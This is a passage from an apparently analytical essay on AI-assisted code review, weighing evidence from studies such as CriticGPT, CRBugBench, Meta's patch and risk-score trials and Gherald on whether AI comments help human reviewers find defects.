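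Reviewers also don't know in advance which comments are wrong, so they have to check the correct ones too. Suppose an AI leaves ten comments, three of them wrong, and each takes four minutes to check. A reviewer who accepts everything spends no time checking and may add three faults. A reviewer who checks every comment adds none but spends 40 minutes, 12 of them on the wrong comments. Most teams will fall somewhere between the two, so a study that measures only harmful edits or only checking time would miss part of the harm.

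This asymmetry didn't appear in Beck and colleagues' task with emissions tables. Participants spent about 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, but everything they needed was on one screen. Bug reports that outsiders send to software projects, sometimes in the hope of a reward, illustrate the asymmetry better. According to *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), many AI-generated reports look convincing at first glance but contain made-up evidence, and the people who sort them may have to run the supposed attack themselves to find out. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes the same problem at cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, which received well-structured reports with no working demonstration of the flaw.

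The same survey cites work by Kabir and colleagues (2024) in which readers preferred AI explanations for their clarity and structure even when the explanations were wrong. Readers who prefer an explanation won't necessarily change code because of it. But if bad reports are as polished as good ones, reviewers can no longer use polish to decide quickly which to check first.

This evidence comes mostly from maintainers' own accounts of their workload, and it may already be out of date. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Reports with AI involvement rose from 0.7% of the total in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. They tended to be more complete than other reports but not necessarily more valid. Among those on which maintainers reached a decision, the share that were valid has been rising by about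 4.9 percentage points a quarter.

Bug reports differ from review comments because a stranger seeking a reward has a reason to exaggerate, and a maintainer can close a doubtful report without holding up a colleague's work. An experiment could directly measure how long developers take to reject false AI review comments. *Harnessing Automated Code Review For Better Code Revision* (Li, Fernandoe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar experiment, in which developers revise their own code after receiving an accurate or incorrect review from either a human or an automated tool. It would test whether incorrect criticism causes resentment and a sense of unfairness that makes the revision worse, and whether it matters if the criticism came from a machine.

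## Do a reviewer and an AI find more defects together than either finds alone?

Wrong comments waste time and sometimes lead to broken code, so an AI reviewer is only worth having if it finds enough defects that people would have missed. That number depends on how much the AI's findings overlap with the human reviewer's. If each finds half of the defects in a change, together they could find anywhere from half of the defects to all of them.

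The lists don't merge by themselves, though. The reviewer has to recognise the correct comments as correct, and has to keep searching the unflagged code. In the notation of the recall formula, the pair beats the AI alone only if

(1 − *a*)·*u* > *a*·(1 − *k*)

To find more defects together than the AI finds alone, the reviewer must find more unflagged defects than the number of correct comments they reject. Suppose a change has 20 defects and the AI flags 12. If the reviewer rejects three correct comments and finds two of the eight defects the AI missed, they end up with 11, one fewer than the AI found alone.

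### OpenAI's contractors and CriticGPT

OpenAI tried this pairing early on. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. They built it to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI trains its models on those ratings.

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. In some cases they wrote a review from scratch, and in others they started with one that already contained CriticGPT's comments, much like the participants in the GPT-4 experiment. They often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, but they added their own less often.

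One sample in the paper shows why deleting comments matters. ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open only files in the folder "/safedir", and the function checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged that files in another folder whose name starts the same way would also pass the check. It also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

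Other contractors compared several reviews of the same code without knowing who wrote each review, and judged whether each one missed any severe problem and whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs. The comparison of people, the model, and the two together used code in which an earlier rater had found a bug.

| Who wrote the review | Covered every severe problem | Contained nitpicks or invented bugs |
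|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Least often | Least often |
| CriticGPT alone | Much more often | Most often |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | No more often than CriticGPT alone | In between |

Raters preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to the unassisted ones in 62.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the results don't show whether the assisted reviews or CriticGPT's own were better. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes the first result as people with CriticGPT outperforming those without it 60% of the time. The improvement is smaller than that sounds, because the figure would be 50% if the help made no difference. The figure also measures which reviews raters preferred, not the number of bugs found.

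So the contractors didn't add to CriticGPT's coverage, but they did remove some of its false claims. The pairing still helped. The researchers could make CriticGPT more cautious by adjusting how it selected comments, but no setting matched the pair's combination of coverage and accuracy. The lack of added coverage suggests that the defects the contractors found themselves only made up for the correct comments they deleted. Both numbers may have been tiny, or both may have been larger.

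Part of the benefit over contractors alone may have come from CriticGPT writing down problems that the contractors noticed but would have left out. On a separate set of planted bugs, CriticGPT also beat the contractors, and McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, more than to gaps in their knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Contractors who rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques rated them that low only 6% of the time. The comparison may overstate CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had criticised, and a persuasive but wrong critique would count as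 a success.

An early AI critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard competition problems. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions worked, without running either. The critic usually couldn't find the bugs itself, and reviewers gain little from an AI that misses the same bugs they do.

### Trials since CriticGPT

Tufano and colleagues' experiment, which appeared a few months later, showed no gain in the number of seeded defects found. CriticGPT was trained to critique code, unlike the GPT-4 they used. The amount of code may matter just as much. ChatGPT's answers in OpenAI's training data averaged about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), much less than a typical program in the Tufano experiment. When a page of code has four comments, there is little unflagged code for a contractor to neglect.

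No published trial appears to have compared human reviewers alone, a model from 2025 or 2026 alone, and the two together on the same known defects. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the company WirelessCar, but the experiment examined which version of an assistant developers preferred. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) proposes a controlled experiment on a related task, repairing security flaws. Its hypothesis is that AI help makes people faster and their repairs less secure, but that they still consider the help useful.

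### Do people and AI find the same things?

Without such a trial, the best evidence on the possible gain comes from comparing separate lists of comments from people and an AI. In the pull requests Crupi and colleagues studied, ChatGPT matched only 10% of people's requests, which suggests that the gain could be large. If about 40% of its additional comments were meaningful, as in the sample they examined, ChatGPT raised around 470 useful points on top of the 447 from people. A reviewer who recognised them all would have roughly doubled the number of useful comments.

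Crupi and colleagues judged more than half of the additional comments they examined to be wrong or too general to act on. That is between three and four such comments per pull request, so a reviewer would have had to read a lot to find the useful ones. When ChatGPT was shown more of each project, it approved 56% of the changes without raising any issue, up from 4%, although people had found something to improve in every one.

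The small overlap also suggests that people and ChatGPT both missed many points. If people raised about 18% of everything worth raising, as they did of ChatGPT's meaningful points, there would be nearly 2,500 points in total, and the combined list would cover less than 40% of them. The true total is probably lower, because people and AI tend to comment on different kinds of things, which shrinks the overlap. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95% of AI agents' comments in 300 open-source projects were about defects or code improvements, while people also discussed testing, tried to understand the change and passed on knowledge.

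Current tools overlap with human reviewers far more when only bugs are counted. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* introduced CRBugBench, a benchmark that includes 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each paired with a known bug. Reviewers caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half were found afterwards. The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 5, had the bug among its top five comments in 79.6% of the changes where reviewers had caught it and in 64.2% of those where they hadn't.

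Several differences could explain why one study found an overlap of 10% and the other almost 80%. Most of the human comments in Crupi and colleagues' sample asked for refactoring, such as a clearer name for a constant, and a second reader could easily have accepted the old name. ChatGPT saw one file at a time, while the agents could search the whole project. It was also a much older model and missed every faulty "if" condition that people had pointed out.

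The benchmark also gives some support to the other explanation of the GPT-4 experiment, that GPT-4 flagged mainly what reviewers would have found anyway. Every model in the benchmark caught more of the bugs that people had caught than of the bugs that people had missed. People and AI therefore don't find bugs independently. The loss of 21 percentage points calculated earlier assumed that they do, so it is probably too high.

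GPT-5 mini is a reasonable stand-in for GPT-4, since it caught 44% of the benchmark's bugs and GPT-4 flagged 42% of the seeded defects. GPT-5 mini caught 54.7% of the bugs that people had found and 33.4% of the others. If GPT-4 had a similar tendency, it would have flagged about 52% of the defects that unaided reviewers find. Assisted reviewers would then have found about 66% of the defects, rather than 71%, if the AI's comments had not disturbed their own search, so their actual result of 50% would be a loss of about 16 points. Overlap alone could explain that result only if GPT-4 had flagged 84% of what unaided reviewers find. That still looks unlikely, but 66% is at the edge of what an experiment with 24 reviews per condition could rule out.

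### What current detection rates leave for the reviewer

The Opus 5 agent caught 71.9% of the bugs, averaged over both halves of the benchmark, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large company repositories.

The paper reports that people alone catch 50% of the bugs and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. The combined figure is a calculation, and no reviewer saw an AI comment to produce it. The 50% reflects how the sample was built, since half of it consists of bugs that people caught. The 82.1% adds the agent's catches, which are 64.2% of the other half. This total assumes that reviewers would accept every correct AI comment and still search as well as they do alone. The benchmark also omits bugs that nobody has noticed, so true recall is probably lower for people, the agent,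 and the two combined.

The recall formula shows the effect of an imperfect merger. Here *a*, the agent's recall, is 0.719, so the agent missed 28.1% of all the bugs. Unaided reviewers caught about 36% of those missed bugs, or 10.2% of the total.

| Correct comments the reviewer accepts | Searches unflagged code as well as before | Finds half as many unflagged bugs | Finds no unflagged bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
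| All | 82% | 77% | 72% |
| 90% | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% | 58% |

A reviewer who accepts every correct comment but stops searching loses about one bug in ten. That is a smaller loss than with GPT-4, because the agent leaves fewer bugs unflagged. Rejecting correct comments, however, now loses more bugs. A reviewer who searches just as thoroughly as before but dismisses one correct comment in seven does no better than the agent alone, and in working projects people act on far fewer than six in seven comments.

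Human search matters more where the agent is weaker. If the agent flags only half of the bugs, a 10-point drop in *u* lowers total recall by 5 points instead of 3. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Agents are worse at finding bugs that aren't visible there, and bugs in large changes. Such bugs aren't easy for people to find either, especially when they are focused on five comments about other lines.

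The paper reports that people are better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. This difference may come partly from how the benchmark counts human misses. A bug that reviewers missed enters the sample only if somebody later reported and fixed it, and people are more likely to report a crash than a confusing class structure.

An AI agent can comment on the right file without identifying the bug. The Opus 5 agent commented on the faulty file in 91.9% of runs but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 75%, so this happened in about one run in six. Such a comment might lead a human reviewer to the bug, or the reviewer might deal with the comment and move on. Alberdi and colleagues' mammography study slightly favours the first possibility, because readers' performance dropped less when the tool had marked something else in the image than when it had marked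 nothing.

The benchmark also doesn't show how hard it would be for a reviewer to recognise the correct comments. The Opus 5 agent made about six comments per change, and the score depended only on whether one of them matched the known bug. The others could describe real defects, trivial issues or problems that don't exist.

The share of unflagged bugs that people find may be falling for reasons unrelated to any particular comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked reviews in open-source AI research repositories. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on pull requests that used AI, and 46% as many on those that didn't. This might be because the code is cleaner, because AI reviewers catch problems first, or because people are reading less closely. If people are reading less closely,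 the 36% in the calculation above is too high.

### People with AI in other tasks

In studies of other tasks, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) and found a gain of 0.64 standard deviations over people alone and a shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the two. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they pooled results from 420 papers on generative AI and found a gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35.

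The newer estimate of the shortfall rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also test the AI alone. For the update, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. A serious error is less likely because the update closely agrees with the older analysis, which used almost entirely different experiments.

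In the 2024 analysis, pairs beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One team gave people the same sort of AI help on two tasks. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

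If the benchmark's figures are roughly right, bug-finding now resembles the hotel-review task more than the bird task. But a person who disagrees with an AI about a hotel review has to replace its answer with their own, whereas a code reviewer can leave the AI's comment in place and add another. The 2024 analysis found losses mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In open-ended tasks, it found a small average gain that could have been due to chance. Code review involves both kinds of task, since listing defects is open-ended and accepting or rejecting a comment is a choice. Pairs ought to do best if reviewers freely add their own comments and are cautious about deleting the AI's, though the CriticGPT contractors did roughly the opposite.

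Dividing the work may help too. In the 2026 update, pairs in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task did better than other pairs when compared with the stronger partner working alone, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may differ in other ways. A code reviewer might, for instance, leave the changed lines to the AI and check how the change affects the rest of the program, where the agents in the benchmark were weakest.

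## Does it matter when and how the comments are shown?

Copilot usually finishes its review before any colleague opens the pull request, so its comments are visible from the start. A tool could instead hide them until the reviewer has read the code, show them only on request, collapse them behind a marker, or post only the few most likely to matter. Any of these would be cheaper than training a better model and might leave reviewers with more attention for unflagged code.

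There is little evidence that the timing or layout of the comments matters. The best experiments on timing studied decisions other than code review, and the best trials of layout measured reviewers' time but not the defects they missed.

### Reading the code first

After the GPT-4 experiment, Tufano and colleagues recommended using the AI's review only after the human review is finished. In that order, the comments can't draw reviewers away from code they have already read. In the 20-defect example, a reviewer who then accepted every correct comment would end with all 14 defects that the reviewer and the AI could find between them. The radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD study worked in a similar order.

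Reading the code before seeing the comments also reduces the harm of dismissing correct ones, because the reviewer's own findings don't depend on them. Based on the CRBugBench figures, a reviewer who starts from the best agent's comments, accepts every correct one and never searches further finds 72% of the bugs. A reviewer who reads the code first has already found half of the bugs, and can reach 72% by accepting about two-thirds of the correct comments about bugs they missed.

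Showing the AI's comments only after a reviewer's first pass assumes that this pass is as careful as an ordinary review. A reviewer who knows that an AI's list is coming may skim. Reviewers who have just decided that a function works may also resist a comment that says otherwise.

The obvious drawback of showing AI comments after an unaided review is the extra time needed to check them. Suppose a reviewer works unaided for 42 minutes, the average in the GPT-4 experiment, and then checks nine AI comments. At four minutes each, the review takes 78 minutes. At a minute and a half each, it takes about 56, no longer than the reviews that started from GPT-4's comments. Nobody has measured how long each check takes when reviewers work this way.

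Part of the first pass also duplicates the AI's work. The best agent in CRBugBench caught most of the bugs people had caught, so a reviewer who can't see its comments will spend time finding and describing problems it has already described. There would have been less duplication with a tool as weak as GPT-4.

None of the code review experiments discussed here tested this order. The nearest evidence comes from people judging meals and school records.

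### Deciding before seeing the answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and choose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI named the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

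Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. In the first, they made a decision before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The main results combine all three designs.

| Ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion visible at once | Designs that made people think first |
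|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was right (calculated) | About 40% | About 72% | About 67% |
| Right choice overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, seeing its suggestion made people less accurate, and the three designs recovered a little under half of that loss. On a stricter measure that also accounted for the replacement, people followed the AI's wrong suggestions 26% of the time instead of 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

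Overall accuracy hardly changed. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the meals the AI got right, but its other figures imply a fall of about 5 percentage points. Those meals were three times as common as the meals it got wrong, so the loss nearly cancelled the 19-point gain on the latter. If the AI had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved the same way, making them think first would have lowered their accuracy by two or three points.

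The experiment also can't show that deciding first caused the improvement. Each design had about 47 users, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, so a 30-second wait may work as well as deciding first. But they cite earlier work by Green and Chen, in which people made better decisions when they chose for themselves before seeing an AI's recommendation.

Workers who said they enjoy mental effort seemed to benefit more than the others, which the researchers treat as a possible source of inequality. The gap was small for choosing the ingredient. When the AI was wrong, correct choices rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% among the others.

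### More time with the answer in view

Slowing the reviewer down might be simpler than hiding the comments. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether extra time helps people who have already seen an AI's answer. These are the student-prediction experiments that Collins criticised. In the first, 47 workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. The researchers had reversed the AI's correct prediction in eight of the 36 cases. Workers disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

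Each worker saw only two reversed predictions at each length, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect of 15 extra seconds is about 1.5 to 27 points. The researchers also chose cases where workers had a fair chance of spotting the mistake. More time is less likely to help a reviewer who doesn't know the rule that a suggested edit breaks.

The second experiment, with 479 workers, gives less support to the idea. One group had 25 seconds for every case in which the model was unsure, while another had about 18 seconds for every case. When the model was unsure and wrong, the first group answered correctly 37.5% of the time and the second 36.4%. Workers who also had 25 seconds but never saw the model's prediction were right 61.8% of the time, about 24 points above the first group.

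Yet overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, because workers without the prediction did worse when the model was right. Collins points out that the conditions that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones. This matches the calculation for the meals, and it suggests that delay or extra thought may not improve decisions at every level of AI quality. Everyone who received predictions saw them before deciding, so Rastogi and colleagues didn't test whether seeing them later would have been better.

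Code review may suffer less from this trade-off, because a reviewer who has found a bug on line 300 can report it and still accept an AI comment about line 40, while a worker who predicts that a student will fail can't also accept the model's prediction that the student will pass. The trade-off returns when the reviewer and the AI disagree about the same line. The two experiments suggest that people who have already made up their minds will then reject some good comments along with the bad ones.

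These workers also made each decision in seconds, with everything they needed on one screen, while a code reviewer who delays opening the AI's comments may have to wait for most of an hour.

### What ten developers at WirelessCar preferred

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* used real code to compare showing comments at the start of a review with offering help on request. Ten developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, each reviewed the same two moderately sized pull requests. Four belonged to the team that owned the code, and six came from other teams.

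The researchers built a chat assistant on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it access to the changes, the rest of the source code and the written requirements. For one pull request, it produced a summary and a list of possible problems before the developer began. For the other, it responded only when the developer asked a question. The pairing of pull requests with versions varied between developers, so that differences between the two changes wouldn't favour either version. The researchers included the version that waited for questions partly because of the GPT-4 experiment.

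The upfront version drew the most enthusiasm, although the paper reports preferences in words such as "many" and "several" rather than as counts. Developers liked it for large pull requests, unfamiliar code and newcomers to a team. One said he would let the AI do most of the work on a small, low-risk change. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted to stay in control of the review, and one was evenly split.

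Some of these conditions fit the recall formula well. A newcomer who would find few defects alone has little to lose by following the AI's list. The same is true of a reviewer who, as one participant put it, usually skims and says the change looks good. An expert in the code has more to lose, and experts were the ones who saw some appeal in the silent version. Large pull requests are harder to justify as a condition, because they contain the most code the AI didn't flag.

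The two versions also differed in more than timing. The upfront version gave an overview of the whole change, while the researchers encouraged users of the silent version to ask specific questions rather than request a summary. Much of the praise was for the overview, so people may have liked being told what a change does without much wanting a list of faults before they read it.

One participant worried about being "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. This person proposed that the assistant explain the code first, and that the reviewer then look for problems before asking the AI whether there are any more. Reviewers would still get the explanation, which people liked most about the upfront version, but they wouldn't see the AI's list of problems, which might steer their search, until later. The researchers didn't test this order. Even the explanation could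 steer attention, since a summary has to describe some changes as more important than others.

Another suggestion was to show the AI's review to the author before a colleague reviews the pull request. The author could fix the simple problems, and the reviewer would see a cleaner change with no AI comments. But the reviewer would probably know that an AI had already checked it, and might be reassured by the lack of comments, as Alberdi's mammography readers perhaps were by unmarked images.

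The researchers didn't plant any defects or count the problems that developers found or missed, so the study can't show which version led to better reviews. They interviewed participants about their opinions right after the two reviews and supplemented the interviews with observation notes. They also helped some participants phrase questions, which could have affected their opinions of the silent version. The longer thesis version of *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* calls the experiment "semi-controlled" and describes the findings as promising directions.

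People's preferences could easily be misleading. When the simulated AI in the meal experiment was wrong, workers did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. One WirelessCar developer guessed that a team missing ten problems today might miss two with such a tool. He may be right, but he couldn't know how many problems he had just missed.

### Meta's trials of open and collapsed patches

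Meta ran much larger trials of layout, though with a different kind of AI help. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a human reviewer's comment and writes a patch to address it. If the patch passes automated checks, it appears below the comment, and the author of the change can apply it.

In the first trial, in October and November 2024, patches written by GPT-4o were visible to both authors and reviewers. In the second, which ran until December, authors still saw the patches, but reviewers had to click to expand them. Each trial used random assignment and compared its layout with having no AI patches.

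| Change compared with no patches | Patches open to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewers spent viewing the change | +6.7% (p below 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
| Time the change spent in review, including waiting | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Total time from publication to closing | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |

(The paper's text gives 5.5% for viewing time as well, apparently by repeating the figure for time in review.)

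Reviewers spent significantly longer looking at changes when the AI's patches were open. Reviews took longer when more patches were visible, even if the reviewer neither approved nor rejected them. Engineers told the researchers that they felt obliged to read and check the patches before accepting a change, so reviewers who had asked for a fix now had a proposed fix to review as well.

Maddila and colleagues conclude that collapsing the patches solved the problem. That is the most natural reading, but the second trial's estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the change in viewing time, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about a 4% decrease to about a 7% increase, which just includes the increase in the first trial. The difference between the two trials' increases probably falls a little short of statistical significance. Meta also never randomly assigned reviewers to open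 or collapsed patches within one trial, and the two trials ran in different weeks.

Reviewers apparently give open patches their attention, but we can't tell from viewing time whether they give the rest of the code less. On a 20-minute review, a 6.7% increase is about 80 seconds. One reviewer might have read everything as carefully as before and spent an extra 80 seconds on the patches. Another might have spent three minutes on the patches and 100 seconds less on everything else. Both would take 80 seconds longer, but only the second would be more likely to miss defects that the comments didn't flag. Meta didn't measure how many defects reviewers missed.

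The reviewers' extra work had no visible effect on how many patches authors used. Of the patches the system could have offered in response to comments asking for a change, authors applied 10.7% when the patches were open to reviewers and 10.5% when they were collapsed. The checking may still have helped by stopping some bad patches and encouraging some good ones. But if reviewers don't need to check every patch, leaving that task to the author seems sensible.

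These patches also arrived after the reviewer had noticed a problem and commented on it, so they couldn't have influenced the search that led to that comment. They could still distract a reviewer who returned to the page later. AI review comments often arrive before the reviewer has read anything, so their layout could matter more.

Collapsing an AI review comment still shows the reviewer where the AI found something if the page keeps a marker on that line. Marks on mammograms seem to be enough to narrow a radiologist's search, even though they give no argument. A collapsed comment might therefore save reading time but still influence where reviewers look. To prevent that, the tool would have to hide the marker too, at least until the reviewer had finished a first pass.

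### How many comments are too many?

A tool that posts more comments will usually catch more defects, but each comment takes time to check. Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 7,416 comments that 29 automated reviewers left on 4,532 pull requests written by AI agents. They used GPT-5.1 to score each comment's relevance to the nearby code from 1 to 10, and the average score was 6.9. They also checked a sample of 200 by hand.

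Pull requests with more comments took longer to merge, with a rank correlation of 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the pull request with more comments always takes longer. Their comments were also less relevant on average (a correlation of −0.20) and less clear (−0.19). These relationships are weak. The number of comments explains only about 4% of the variation in how pull requests ranked for time to merge.

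Fatima and colleagues call the number of comments the primary driver of longer resolution times, but their data can't show that comments cause the delay. Large or faulty changes attract more comments and also take longer to finish, and the researchers didn't adjust for size. Longer resolution times could also lead to more comments, because a pull request that stays open for a week may go through several versions, each of which attracts new comments. Some projects may also merge slowly and happen to use bots that comment a lot.

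The fall in relevance has several possible explanations too. A bot might run out of good points after its first few comments, as the researchers suggest. Bots that comment more might also write worse comments from the start. More than half of the comments fell outside the researchers' categories of feedback, such as bug fixes and testing, and many were status notices or remarks about configuration. A pull request with many of these would have a low average relevance even if its comments about bugs were excellent.

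In the study, pull requests with more relevant comments were also slightly less likely to be merged (a correlation of −0.09). Presumably relevant comments often point to real problems, and changes with real problems are less likely to be accepted. Reading the study's correlations as causal could be misleading, since this one would then imply that bots could get more changes merged by writing less relevant comments.

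Still, there are good reasons to limit the number of comments. A developer at WirelessCar said that when automated checks raise too many false alarms, "you stop reading them" and then miss the real issues. Weak comments could lower *k* in the recall formula (the share of correct comments that reviewers keep) and also leave reviewers less time to search unflagged code.

A rough calculation suggests when a tool might stop showing comments. Unaided reviewers in the GPT-4 experiment found about two seeded defects in 42 minutes, or one every 21 minutes. If a comment takes four minutes to check and has a one in five chance of being right, a reviewer spends 20 minutes checking comments for every real defect. Comments with worse odds would take more time per defect than reading on unaided, though a serious possible defect, such as a leak of users' passwords, would be worth checking at much longer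 odds. A possible spelling mistake in a log message might not be worth four minutes even if the AI was certain.

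## Do risk scores, confidence cues and AI labels send attention to the right places?

An AI comment takes time to check because it claims that something specific is wrong. A tool could instead mark a file as risky, shade a few low-confidence lines or label a function as AI-written, and leave the reviewer to work out whether anything is wrong. These cues give the reviewer no claim to refute and no ready-made edit to accept, but they also don't help the reviewer recognise a defect.

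As with marks on mammograms, whether a cue helps reviewers find more of the defects overall depends on how many of them are in the code it marks. No study of these cues seems to have counted defects found in the marked code separately from those found elsewhere.

### Gherald and the history of a change

Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, tested a tool called Gherald, which shows reviewers the history behind a change. They had first tried a model that predicts which changes will cause bugs, but at least half of its alarms were false. Gherald instead gives separate risk scores for the author, the files and the methods (named blocks of code) involved. The author's score is higher for someone who has made few changes to the project, or few to these files. The score for a file or method is

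log(*c* + 2) × (*b* + 1) / (*c* − *b* + 1)

where *c* is the number of recent changes to it and *b* the number of recent bugs in it, with older ones counting for less. A file with nine recent changes and four bugs scores about eight times as high as one with nine changes and no bugs. None of this tells the reviewer what might be wrong with the new code.

The 48 participants were graduate students and Java developers. Each reviewed three small changes from Apache Commons Lang, a Java utility library that was presumably unfamiliar to many of them. They first ranked the changes by risk and then looked for functional defects in each. Every set of three contained two or three known defects.

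| Measure | 26 people with Gherald | 22 people without it | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of changes ranked in the right order (mean) | 77% | 53% | 0.012 |
| Share of known defects found (mean) | 30% | 12% | 0.03 |
| People who found at least one known defect | 13 | 5 | Not reported |
| Known defects found per hour (mean) | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.0503 |

Ranking the changes at random would get half the pairs right on average, so people without Gherald did hardly better than guessing. A maintainer who already knows which files tend to break would have less to gain from Gherald. Yu and colleagues suggest that the results reflect the experience of newcomers.

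The evidence on defects is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.06. They had aimed for 106 participants, but only 90 finished, and they excluded 42 of those for reasons such as not understanding the changes or taking an unusually long or short time. If Gherald affected who was excluded, the two remaining groups may not be comparable.

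Yu and colleagues report no significant gain in speed, measured as defects found per hour, but the p-value was only 0.0003 above the usual threshold. Defects per hour is also almost the same measure as total defects found (the correlation is 0.94), so it would be a mistake to conclude that Gherald helps reviewers find more defects but doesn't make them faster. The paper doesn't give review times separately for the two groups.

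It is also unclear why people with Gherald found more defects. Across all participants, the correlation between ranking the changes correctly and finding the defects was only 0.07, although the researchers had expected better judges of risk to be better reviewers. With 48 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.35, so there may be some link. Seeing past bugs on the screen may instead have prompted people to look harder at everything, much as the mention of security did in the experiment with the password log.

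### The low-risk changes had no known defects to miss

The experiment can't show whether Gherald made people miss more defects in low-risk code. Yu and colleagues wanted to test an accurate signal, so they chose changes whose risk scores matched how many defects they contained per line. In every set, one change had no known defects, so a reviewer who followed Gherald and skimmed it would miss none.

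The middle change in each set contained a defect, so results for that change could partly answer the question, but the paper reports how many people found a defect for each set, not for each change. A tougher test would put a serious bug in an experienced author's change to a file with a clean record. Gherald would then direct reviewers away from the bug, as any tool based on history sometimes will.

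The results also hint that a risk cue leaves much of the work to the reviewer. Three of the changes concerned hexadecimal and octal numbers, and none of the 20 graduate students in a pilot found the defects in them. Among people in the main experiment whose set included one of these changes, three of the nine with Gherald found any known defect, compared with one of the seven without it. These numbers are tiny, but knowing that a method has a history of problems is unlikely to help a reviewer who doesn't know how Java writes hexadecimal numbers, whereas a comment naming the missing prefix might.

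### Meta's extra reviewer and warning

Meta has tried risk scores on a much larger scale. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident once it is live. For the riskiest 5% of changes, the review page shows a warning and highlights the snippets that look most dangerous.

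Over five weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 15,794 of these risky changes to ordinary review or to a new procedure that automatically added an extra reviewer with relevant experience. Under the new procedure, authors who tried to merge a change without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer saw a warning, which they could bypass by giving a reason.

The share of changes that ended below the risk threshold rose by 9.56% in relative terms. The paper doesn't give the starting share, but if it was 20% under ordinary review, it was about 22% under the new procedure. Reviewers also wrote 6.18% more comments, and authors produced 4.89% more versions of each change.

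The paper's abstract reports a 0.45% increase in reviewing time, but this figure covers the whole period from publishing a change to merging it, including waiting. The time reviewers spent viewing the change rose by 0.97%, or about 12 seconds on a 20-minute review. That increase is surprisingly small for a procedure that adds a reviewer. Perhaps the added reviewer often replaced someone else who would have read the change, or often approved it after a quick look.

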